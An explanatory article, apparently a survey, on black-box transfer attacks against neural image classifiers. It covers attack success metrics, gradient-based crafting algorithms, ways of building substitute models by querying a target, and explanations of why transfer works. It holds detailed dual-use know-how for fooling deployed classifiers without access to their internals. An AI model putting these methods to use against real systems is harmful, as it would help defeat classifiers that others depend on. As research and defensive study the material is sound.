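# Black-box transfer attacks on neural classifiers: targeted and untargeted success, substitute models and mixed attacks

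## What is a black-box transfer attack, and what counts as success?

A black-box transfer attack is a way to make a machine-learning classifier give wrong answers without seeing how it works inside. The attacker trains or downloads another classifier, called the *substitute model* (also surrogate or source model), and alters an input within a small set limit until the substitute gets it wrong. An input altered within this limit that a classifier gets wrong is called an *adversarial example*. The attacker then submits the altered input to the classifier they want to fool, called the *target model*. This often works, because an input that misleads one neural network has a fair chance of misleading another that does the same job.

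Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. Altered digits that always fooled a network trained on the first half also fooled a network of the same shape trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the average size of the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for random noise was 2.7%. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to craft such inputs with much less computation. They also noticed that different models that misclassify the same example often assign it the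 same wrong class.

### Classifier, loss and perturbation budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and outputs one score per class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the network first computes a raw score $Z(x)_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers $F(x)_i$ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, which users treat as probabilities. The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest $F(x)_i$.

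Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $J(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. It is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without bound as that probability falls towards 0. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. To choose the change, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, but it requires the weights.

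An attacker free to change everything could swap a photograph of a dog for one of a cat, so the problem needs a limit. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between the original $x$ and the altered $x'$:

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed, $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. Carlini and Wagner consider none of them a perfect measure of how similar images look to people.

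Most work on transfer now uses the $L_\infty$ norm with a budget of 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used this setting in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) still describe it as common practice in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The same budget would be much stricter under the $L_2$ norm. If every one of $N$ pixel values moves by $\varepsilon$, the $L_\infty$ distance is $\varepsilon$ but the $L_2$ distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, which is more than 500 times as large for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels.

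### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the target model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. Black-box access is anything less than that. Wang and colleagues classify black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks use the numerical scores that the target model returns, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. A decision-based attacker can search by trial and error, but Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) say in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that it typically takes thousands of queries to make the alteration reasonably small. A transfer attack can work without querying the target model, although some attackers do query it beforehand to label training data for the substitute.

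The attack has three steps:

1. Obtain a substitute that performs the same task as the target model.
2. Craft altered inputs on the substitute, using its gradients. This is an ordinary white-box attack, since the attacker holds the weights.
3. Submit the altered inputs to the target model.

In one experiment, Dong and colleagues used Inception v3 as the substitute and its successor, Inception v4, as the target. Inception v3 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers altered 1,000 photographs using only the gradients of Inception v3, then counted how many Inception v4 misclassified.

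### The crafting algorithms

Five attack algorithms appear throughout the literature. In a transfer attack, they all run on the substitute model, so the losses, logits and gradients in their formulas are the substitute's.

The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no other change within an $L_\infty$ budget could raise it more. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. For a linear score over $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, and $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands for a photograph. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel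 scale of 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9%.

The **basic iterative method** (BIM), which many papers call I-FGSM, repeats the step at a smaller size $\eta$, starting from $x_0 = x$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced it:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\}$$

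The clipping pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or left the valid range. The authors moved each pixel by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 20 when $\varepsilon = 16$.

**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) has the same form, with a general projection in place of the clipping:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)}\big(x_k + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big)$$

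Here $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(x)$ is the set of all inputs within the budget, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside this set to the nearest point inside it. Under $L_\infty$ this amounts to clipping, so PGD and BIM take identical steps. In practice, they usually differ in that PGD starts from a random point within the budget. The method is closely associated with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which also reports training networks to withstand it.

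The **momentum iterative method** (MIM, or MI-FGSM), from Dong and colleagues, follows a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

$$m_{k+1} = \mu\, m_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}(m_{k+1})$$

The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients count. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to BIM, and at $\mu = 1$, the value the paper uses, all past gradients count equally.

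Success on the substitute poorly predicts success on the target model. In the Inception experiment, BIM and MIM both fooled the substitute on every image, but BIM fooled Inception v4 on only 22.8% of them and MIM on 48.8%. FGSM fooled the substitute on only 72.3% of images but fooled Inception v4 on 28.2%, more than BIM did.

The **Carlini–Wagner attack** works differently. Instead of spending a fixed budget, it looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

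$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the logit of class $t$ rises relative to the highest other logit, until $t$ leads by a margin of $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. With $\kappa = 0$, the result lies just across the substitute's decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ gives an example that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence, and they used such examples to test transfer. Dong and colleagues left methods of this kind out of their comparison because the attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change.

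### Untargeted and targeted success

Write $C_T$ for the label that the target model assigns. Given an altered input $x'$ within the budget, an untargeted attack succeeds if

$$C_T(x') \ne y,$$

that is, if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if

$$C_T(x') = t, \quad t \ne y,$$

where $t$, the *target class*, is a wrong label that the attacker picked in advance.

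An attacker makes a gradient method targeted by replacing $y$ with $t$ and stepping down the loss instead of up. Targeted FGSM is therefore $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,t))$. The Carlini–Wagner formula is already targeted. For the untargeted version, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) gives $f(x') = \max(Z(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i,\, -\kappa)$, which falls as any other class overtakes the correct one.

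Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so on a given set of altered inputs the targeted rate cannot exceed the untargeted rate. If the target model gives a wrong label other than $t$, the targeted attack fails even though the classifier is wrong. For targeted attacks, the *defence success rate* (the share of inputs on which the attacker fails) can therefore be high while the classifier's accuracy is low.

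An untargeted success means less when the classes are similar. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are, and Kurakin and colleagues found it uninteresting to make a classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore proposed targeting the least likely class, the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean image. This tends to produce errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

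The choice of target class $t$ also affects the result. For each image, Carlini and Wagner tried a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest one. In their tests on MNIST, with full access to the network, the attack always succeeded under all three rules, but the average $L_2$ change it needed was 1.94 for the easiest class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. With a fixed limit on the change, such differences would affect the success rate, so a targeted success rate means little unless it is reported with the rule for choosing $t$.

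### One run, three success rates

Papers often call every output of an attack algorithm an adversarial example, whether or not it fools a classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the more careful term *candidate* adversarial images. The looser usage makes attack success rates ambiguous, because it leaves unclear which images belong in the denominator.

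In an invented example, an untargeted attack is run on 1,000 images. Before the attack, the target model labels 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. Afterwards it mislabels 280 of the 800 and still mislabels the other 200. On the substitute, the attack turned 500 correct labels into wrong ones, and the target model mislabels 275 of those 500 altered images.

| Denominator | Target model's errors | Out of | Rate |
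|---|---|---|---|
| All attacked inputs | 480 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Inputs the target model first classified correctly | 280 | 800 | 35% |
| Examples that had already fooled the substitute | 275 | 500 | 55% |

The 48% is the target model's error rate under attack, and 200 of the 480 errors were not caused by the attack. The review by Wang and colleagues uses the same kind of formula, dividing the number of misclassified adversarial examples by the number of all adversarial examples. It does not require the clean images to have been classified correctly, although the review's glossary reserves the term "benign sample" for inputs that networks can classify correctly. The weaker the classifier, the more its ordinary mistakes inflate such a figure. Carlini and Wagner make a related point about measuring the size of the change. If a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an untargeted attack needs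 no change on the other 20% of inputs.

Dividing by the 800 isolates the damage the attack did. Many researchers get the same effect by filtering the images beforehand. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that all seven of their models classified correctly, and Maho and colleagues used 100 images that all 48 of theirs classified correctly. The filter makes models easier to compare, but it discards every image that any model misclassifies, so the attacks are tested on relatively easy images.

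The 55% is the transfer rate as Kurakin and colleagues define it. They keep only the images that the substitute labels correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, then measure the share of these altered images that the target model also mislabels. This corresponds to an attacker who tests each altered image on the substitute and submits only those that fool it. The definition doesn't require the target model to have labeled the clean image correctly, so it may have already mislabeled some of the 275 before they were altered.

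Kurakin and colleagues published both the transfer rate and the plain error rate for the same pairs of models, using 1,000 random images and a budget of 16. For two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, the results were:

| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate on all altered images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 52% |
| BIM | 46% | 51% |
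| Iterated least-likely-class attack | 13% | 32% |

FGSM and BIM have almost the same error rate, but their transfer rates differ by ten percentage points. The least-likely-class attack's error rate is more than twice its transfer rate, and most of that gap probably comes from mistakes the target would make without any attack. In these experiments the substitute, Inception v3, labelled about 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and the attack fooled it almost every time, so roughly 780 of 1,000 images would pass the transfer rate's filter. Thirteen per cent of those is about 100 errors, whereas the unfiltered count is 320. The substitute would misclassify about as many clean images as the remaining 220 or so, and a near-identical network would misclassify most of the same ones.

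Both columns also count any wrong label as a success, even though the least-likely-class attack aims for one label. The 13% is therefore an untargeted success rate for a targeted attack, and the targeted rate can't be higher. Counting only images classified as $t$ would have removed most of the problem with ordinary mistakes, since a misclassified clean image will rarely get that one label out of 1,000.

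The transfer rate also depends on what counts as an error. ImageNet results often use a top-5 rule, under which the classifier is wrong only if the correct label is missing from its five most probable classes. For the same pair of networks, this rule lowers the transfer rate of BIM from 46% to 15%, but that of FGSM only from 56% to 50%.

A success rate also holds only for the budget at which it was measured. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the substitute grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target model grew by more than 20%. Maho and colleagues object to reporting the rate without the size of the alteration. If the substitute is unusually robust and the target model is weak, fooling the substitute takes an alteration large enough to fool almost any weaker model, so the rate is high even if the substitute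 gave a poor direction for the alteration. They instead plot the share of images fooled against the full range of alteration sizes, and compare that curve with those of a white-box attack and a query-based attack on the same target model.

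## How does an attacker obtain a substitute model?

An attacker can obtain a substitute in four ways, which differ in how much data and how many queries to the target model they require.

| Route | Data the attacker needs | Queries needed to build the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Download a public pretrained model | None | None |
| Train on the target model's data | The training set with its labels | None |
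| Label inputs by querying the target model | A small seed set, without labels | Hundreds to thousands for handwritten digits |
| Generate the inputs as well | None | About ten thousand to several million |

Downloading a model takes the least effort, but it only works if someone has published a model for the same task. Such models are easy to find for ImageNet. Dong and colleagues, for example, used Inception v3 as a substitute to attack Inception v4. An attacker can also download several models and craft one input against all of them.

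If no suitable model exists, the attacker can train one on the data that the target model's owner used. The labels come with the data, so this takes no queries. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack that uses only training data a *pure black-box attack*. Training on small images takes a modest amount of computation. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) trained four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each took between one and seven hours on four graphics processors and reached an accuracy of 90% to 94%. The data are harder to obtain, since many commercial systems are trained on large private collections.

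### Labels from the target model

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to manage without the training set. Their attacker can submit any input to the target model but sees only the label that comes back. Querying every possible input is out of the question, since a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels has $256^{784}$ possible values. The researchers also tried querying random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. Their algorithm instead grows a small set of realistic inputs:

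1. Collect a seed set $S_0$. For digits, the researchers used either 150 images from the MNIST test set or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target model for the label $C_T(x)$ of each input $x$ in the set.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these inputs and labels.
5. Compute the substitute's Jacobian at each $x$. This is a matrix with one row per class, which gives the rate at which that class's output $F(x)_j$ changes with each pixel. Take the row for the label $C_T(x)$ and use its signs to make a new input:

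$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x F(x)_{C_T(x)}\big)$$

6. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

Papernot and colleagues call step 5 *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*. It moves every pixel by $\lambda$, which they set to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. They reason that the attacker most needs labels in directions where the output varies. A positive $\lambda$ raises the substitute's score for the assigned label and a negative one lowers it. When they switched the sign every few rounds, the substitute gave the same label as a neural-network target on 89% of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78% when $\lambda$ stayed positive. They suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping cancels the change.

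Each input produces one new input, so the set doubles every round. A seed set of $n$ inputs grows to $n \cdot 2^{k}$ after $k$ augmentations. Four rounds of training include three augmentations:

| Round of training | Inputs, from a seed set of 150 | Inputs, from a seed set of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 600 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 400,000 |

An attacker who stores the labels queries each input only once, so the last row is also the total number of queries. An attacker who queried the whole set again every round would need 2,250 queries with the smaller seed set or 750,000 with the larger. The larger seed set is the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Mahmood and colleagues consider an attacker who starts from the full training data.

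Papernot and colleagues slow the doubling by augmenting the whole set for the first $\sigma$ rounds, then only a random sample of $\kappa$ inputs per round. After $\rho$ rounds, the query count is $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$ instead of $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$. With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$, $\kappa = 400$ and $\rho = 10$, this comes to 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Sampling reduced agreement with the target model from 89% to 83% in the experiment with alternating signs.

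### Target models without gradients

The algorithm needs only labels from the target model. The attacker computes the Jacobian in step 5, and later the gradients for crafting adversarial examples, from the substitute, so only the substitute must be differentiable. The target could be a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests and has no useful gradient.

Papernot and colleagues trained neural-network substitutes for five kinds of classifier on MNIST. After nine rounds, the substitute for a decision tree agreed with it on 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four. They did not report how often adversarial examples transferred to the tree.

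Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured transfer to a model of this kind in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*. As a defence, they replaced the last layers of a neural network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a success rate of 0% when they ran it directly on this model, because it had no gradient to follow. An attack through a substitute worked almost as well on the random-forest version as on the ordinary network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, it fooled the random-forest version on 43.1% of images and the ordinary network on 45.7%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, the rates for one pair of models were 69.7% and 70.3%.

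### From digits to photographs

In the same experiments, building a substitute was much harder for photographs. For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues raised the seed set from 150 to 1,500 images and ran five augmentations, but their substitutes classified only 40% to 46% of test images correctly, compared with 83% to 94% for the target models. With a budget of 0.03, close to the usual limit for CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks succeeded 12% to 20% of the time.

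Five doublings of 1,500 images give 48,000, almost as many as in the real CIFAR-10 training set, so the number of inputs can't explain the poor accuracy. The cause is probably a lack of variety, since all 48,000 inputs are slightly shifted copies of 1,500 photographs, and photographs of dogs differ from one another far more than handwritten sevens do. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports results that fit this explanation. Even with 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Papernot and colleagues' method reached only 28% to 33% untargeted success and 6% to 8% targeted success, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 0.03).

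The perturbation budget explains part of the contrast with digits. In Papernot and colleagues' best-known result, a commercially hosted digit classifier mislabelled 84% of their adversarial examples at a budget of 0.3, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Against an MNIST classifier on their own machine, the rate was 22% at a budget of 0.25 and 85% at 0.5. People can still read a digit after a change of 0.3, but Hashemi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images hard to recognise beyond about 0.13.

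At an equal budget, the CIFAR-10 photographs were easier to attack than the MNIST digits. Ding and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 45% to 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, but needed a budget of 0.4 to reach 43% to 46% on MNIST. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and an MNIST image has 784, so small changes can add up over more values. The method's weakness on photographs is that it needs changes large enough for people to notice.

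Hashemi and colleagues had even less success with 150 seed images from CIFAR-10. Only 1% of their examples fooled the target model at a budget of 8, and 32% did at a budget of 32. But the target had two defences, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary photograph classifiers.

### Training without data

An attacker with no images can train a *generator*, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. The attacker generates a batch of images, queries the target model for their labels, and trains the substitute to give the same labels. The attacker then updates the generator so that the next batch will be more informative. The images don't have to be recognisable to a person.

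Early versions set the two networks against each other. With $G$ for the generator, $S$ for the substitute, $T$ for the target model and $d$ for a measure of how far two outputs differ, the goal was

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[d\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is the random input. The generator is trained to produce images on which the two models disagree, and the substitute is trained to remove the disagreement. The difficulty is that improving the generator requires the gradient of $T$, which the attacker doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues examined two such methods. In one, called DaST, both training losses swung sharply and the substitute's accuracy stayed around 10%. The other, DFME, estimates the missing gradient from the target model's scores and trained more steadily. However, its generator stopped producing images from which the substitute could learn anything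 new.

Zhang and colleagues removed the target model from the generator's training. They picked labels at random and trained the generator to make images to which the substitute assigned those labels, with an extra term that spread the images evenly over the classes. They then queried the target model and trained the substitute to match it, giving extra weight to images on which the two models disagreed. With 250,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8, PGD examples reached 99.4% untargeted and 72.3% targeted success. Using the target model's probabilities as well as its labels did not improve the results in this test (99.0% and 69.1%).

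*KOEnsAttack* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks together as the substitute. After the generator produces an image, the attacker moves it in small gradient steps towards a region where the two networks disagree, so that the target model's label will contradict at least one of them. The attacker then trains both networks on that label, with a penalty that discourages them from giving similar scores to the remaining classes. The penalty is meant to keep the networks different, so that an input that fools both is more likely to fool the target model. Most of the gain came from moving the images, which raised targeted success from 49% to 94% on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 network as the target. The penalty alone raised it to 55%.

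Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only labels. Their results with PGD were:

| Dataset | Classes | Target model | Queries | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | ResNet-18 | 2 million | 97.4% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-34 | 3 million | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-34 | 4 million | 97.9% | 60.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | ResNet-50 | 4 million | 78.2% | 15.2% |

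As the number of classes grows, targeted success drops sharply, while untargeted success drops much less. The paper does not state a perturbation budget, and it calculates success rates over all adversarial examples, so the rates are hard to compare with those from other work.

Yang and colleagues also ran Zhang and colleagues' method on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the same kind of target that Zhang and colleagues used. With 8 million queries, it reached 52.9% untargeted and 27.2% targeted success, far below the 99.4% and 72.3% that Zhang and colleagues reported with 250,000 queries. The two papers used different substitute architectures and may have used different budgets. The gap is large enough that a query count from one paper is a poor guide to how many queries the same method would need in another setting.

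### Paying once or paying per image

Three million queries is 60 for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set. But the attacker makes them only once and can then craft any number of adversarial examples without further queries. A search that queries the target model directly needs new queries for every image. If such a search took 2,000 queries per image, the substitute would require fewer queries in total beyond 1,500 images.

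An attacker who wants to alter only a few images can use fewer queries by building a substitute that is accurate only near those images. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) starts with about ten images and the target model's scores for them, trains a small network on these, and crafts adversarial examples for one chosen image. If an example fails on the target model, the attack adds it to the training set with the target's scores and trains the network again. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, successful attacks took an average of 33 queries to find the first adversarial example. With a larger substitute, ResNet-18, they took 530 because it needed more starting data.

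Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that this procedure eventually succeeds if the substitute closely reproduces the target model's scores on every training input, the difference between the two models doesn't change too abruptly from one input to the next, and the attack on the substitute always finds an example within the budget. The failed examples all lie in a limited region around the original image, so eventually two of them must be close together. The attacker has already trained the substitute to match the target model at the earlier one, so the two models must nearly match at the later one too, and that example transfers. The proof doesn't establish how many queries this will take, and it doesn't cover target models that return only labels.

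In a related approach, Hashemi and colleagues add random noise to the images they want to attack, query the target model for the logits of the noisy copies, and train the substitute to reproduce those logits. In a test on 100 MNIST images, the average $L_2$ change needed to fool the target was 1.57, compared with 3.10 when they trained on the same images without noise. An attack with full access to the target model needed 1.25. Their attacker has an additional advantage because the crafting procedure checks each attempt against the target model.

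### Does a more accurate substitute transfer better?

How often a substitute agrees with the target model on ordinary inputs may be a poor guide to how well attacks transfer. Papernot and colleagues concluded that there is "no strong correlation" between a substitute's accuracy and transfer, based on three substitutes for a traffic-sign classifier. One had an accuracy of 60% and the other two 71%, yet the least accurate transferred as well as the others or better. At a budget of 0.3, all three had transfer rates between 64% and 69%.

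In their own MNIST results, however, adversarial examples from more accurate substitutes tended to transfer more often. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures against one target model. The substitutes' accuracies ranged from 69% to 83%, and their transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%. The correlation between accuracy and transfer rate works out at 0.88, or 0.81 without the substitute that had the same architecture as the target. This doesn't prove that accuracy causes transfer, because the architecture may have affected both. Removing the convolutional layers produced the largest drop in transfer.

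Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy and attack success rose together as they trained a substitute, and called the two "highly correlated". But when they compared finished substitutes on CIFAR-10, a large difference in accuracy came with almost no difference in untargeted success. Their own substitute had 61.9% accuracy and a 98.0% success rate, while the substitute from DFME had only 43.9% accuracy and a 97.8% success rate. Both success rates were so close to 100% that the more accurate substitute had little room to do better.

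Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while transfer changes. When Papernot and colleagues increased the augmentation step $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the substitute's accuracy changed by no more than 3%, but its transfer rate at a budget of 0.25 fell from 22% to 11%. Clean accuracy can help an attacker discard a substitute that has barely learned the task, but it is unreliable for choosing between two that have learned it. Papernot and colleagues suggest training several architectures and keeping the one with the highest attack success, which takes some extra queries to test adversarial examples on the target model.

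## Why do examples crafted on one model fool another, and which substitutes work best?

An attacker crafts adversarial examples using the substitute's gradients, so the attack transfers when a change that raises the substitute's loss also raises the target model's loss. Attacks can therefore transfer poorly even between two models that agree on almost every clean image. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a simple condition for when a change raises both losses.

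### The angle between two gradients

Write $J_S$ for the substitute's loss and $J_T$ for the target model's. For a small change $\delta$, the target model's loss is approximately

$$J_T(x+\delta, y) \approx J_T(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J_T(x,y).$$

The attacker doesn't know $\nabla_x J_T$. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best they can do is spend all of $\varepsilon$ along the substitute's gradient, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, \nabla_x J_S / \|\nabla_x J_S\|_2$. Putting this into the formula gives the rise in the target model's loss:

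$$\Delta J_T \approx \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x J_T\|_2 \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target model, the attacker would have $\cos\theta = 1$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

In an invented example, a two-class target model has a loss of 0.2 on a clean image, so it gives the correct label a probability of 82%. It misclassifies the image once that probability falls below 50%. The budget is 0.5.

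| Angle | Cosine | Size of target model's gradient | Rise in loss | Probability of correct label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 | 30% | Fooled |
| 80° | 0.17 | 4 | 0.35 | 58% | Not fooled |
| 80° | 0.17 | 8 | 0.69 | 41% | Fooled |

The attack fails at 80°, but it succeeds at the same angle if the target model's gradient is twice as large. A high transfer rate can therefore mean that the substitute was well chosen or that the target model is easy to attack.

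Even an angle of 80° is useful to an attacker, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A random direction in $N$ dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ with any fixed direction. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, this is about 0.002, so a perturbation at 80°, which has a cosine of 0.17, raises the loss about 90 times as much as random noise of the same size.

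Under an $L_\infty$ budget, FGSM uses only the signs of the substitute's gradient, so the substitute only needs to match the signs of the target's gradient. If the signs match on pixels that carry a share $a$ of the target gradient's total magnitude, the attack raises the target's loss by $2a - 1$ times as much as a white-box attack would. A 60% share therefore gives a fifth of the white-box increase.

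The formula is exact only if the loss is linear. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for larger changes when the loss curves little, as in strongly regularised models, whose training penalises large weights. They tested it on handwritten eights and nines from MNIST, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the target model and the substitute. They used several learning algorithms, from linear classifiers to small neural networks, and trained a simple, strongly regularised model and a more complex one with each. The cosine correlated significantly with the ratio of the target model's error rate under transfer to its error rate under a white-box attack.

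The simple versions were also better substitutes on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. The researchers attribute this partly to a lower variance of the loss:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[J_S(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[J_S(x,y)\big]^2,$$

where $D$ ranges over training sets drawn from the same distribution. A complex model's loss can have many sharp peaks, and retraining on a new sample moves them. An attack that climbs one of these peaks exploits an accident of one training set, which another model is unlikely to share.

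An attacker can estimate the variance by retraining the substitute, but can't measure the cosine without the target model's gradient. The formula also doesn't explain why two separately trained models would have aligned gradients.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Gradient alignment concerns a single direction, but a classifier is usually vulnerable in many. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular changes would fool a network. If each change must have a cosine of at least $c$ with the gradient, at most $1/c^2$ are possible, because the squared cosines between the gradient and perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With $c = 0.15$, the limit is 44.

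They then tested each change on a second network. With MNIST digits and an $L_2$ budget of 5, the averages per image were:

| Type of network | Directions that fool the substitute | Directions that also fool the target model | Random mixtures of the directions that fool the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63% |

The last column shows that the directions span a continuous region of adversarial examples, much of which the two models share. The overlap is far smaller for convolutional networks, which most image classifiers used at the time. The budget was also large, since about a third of it was enough on average to fool an ordinary neural network in a separate measurement on MNIST.

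Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries lie. For two ordinary neural networks, the substitute's boundary was on average 1.64 from a digit in the adversarial direction, and the target's was only 0.32 nearer or farther. An attacker who moves a digit about 20% farther than the substitute's boundary will therefore often cross the target's too. This helps explain why Kurakin and colleagues gained so many transferable examples by doubling a budget that was already large enough to fool the substitute. The gap between boundaries was much larger when the substitute was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin.

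However, models trained on the same task don't always have nearby boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell threes from sevens, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then marked two central pixels in every image, using opposite signs for threes and the same sign for sevens. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a quadratic one can, because the product of the two values is negative for threes and positive for sevens. Both classifiers were accurate and still easy to fool, but they relied on different information, so the changes that fooled one did not fool the other.

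### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make shared information the centre of their explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0.$$

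It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people barely notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features. If two networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data, a change that reverses those features will fool both.

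To test whether such features exist, the researchers trained networks on images that all looked mislabelled. They took each training image, altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class, and gave it that class as its label. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might thus carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels:

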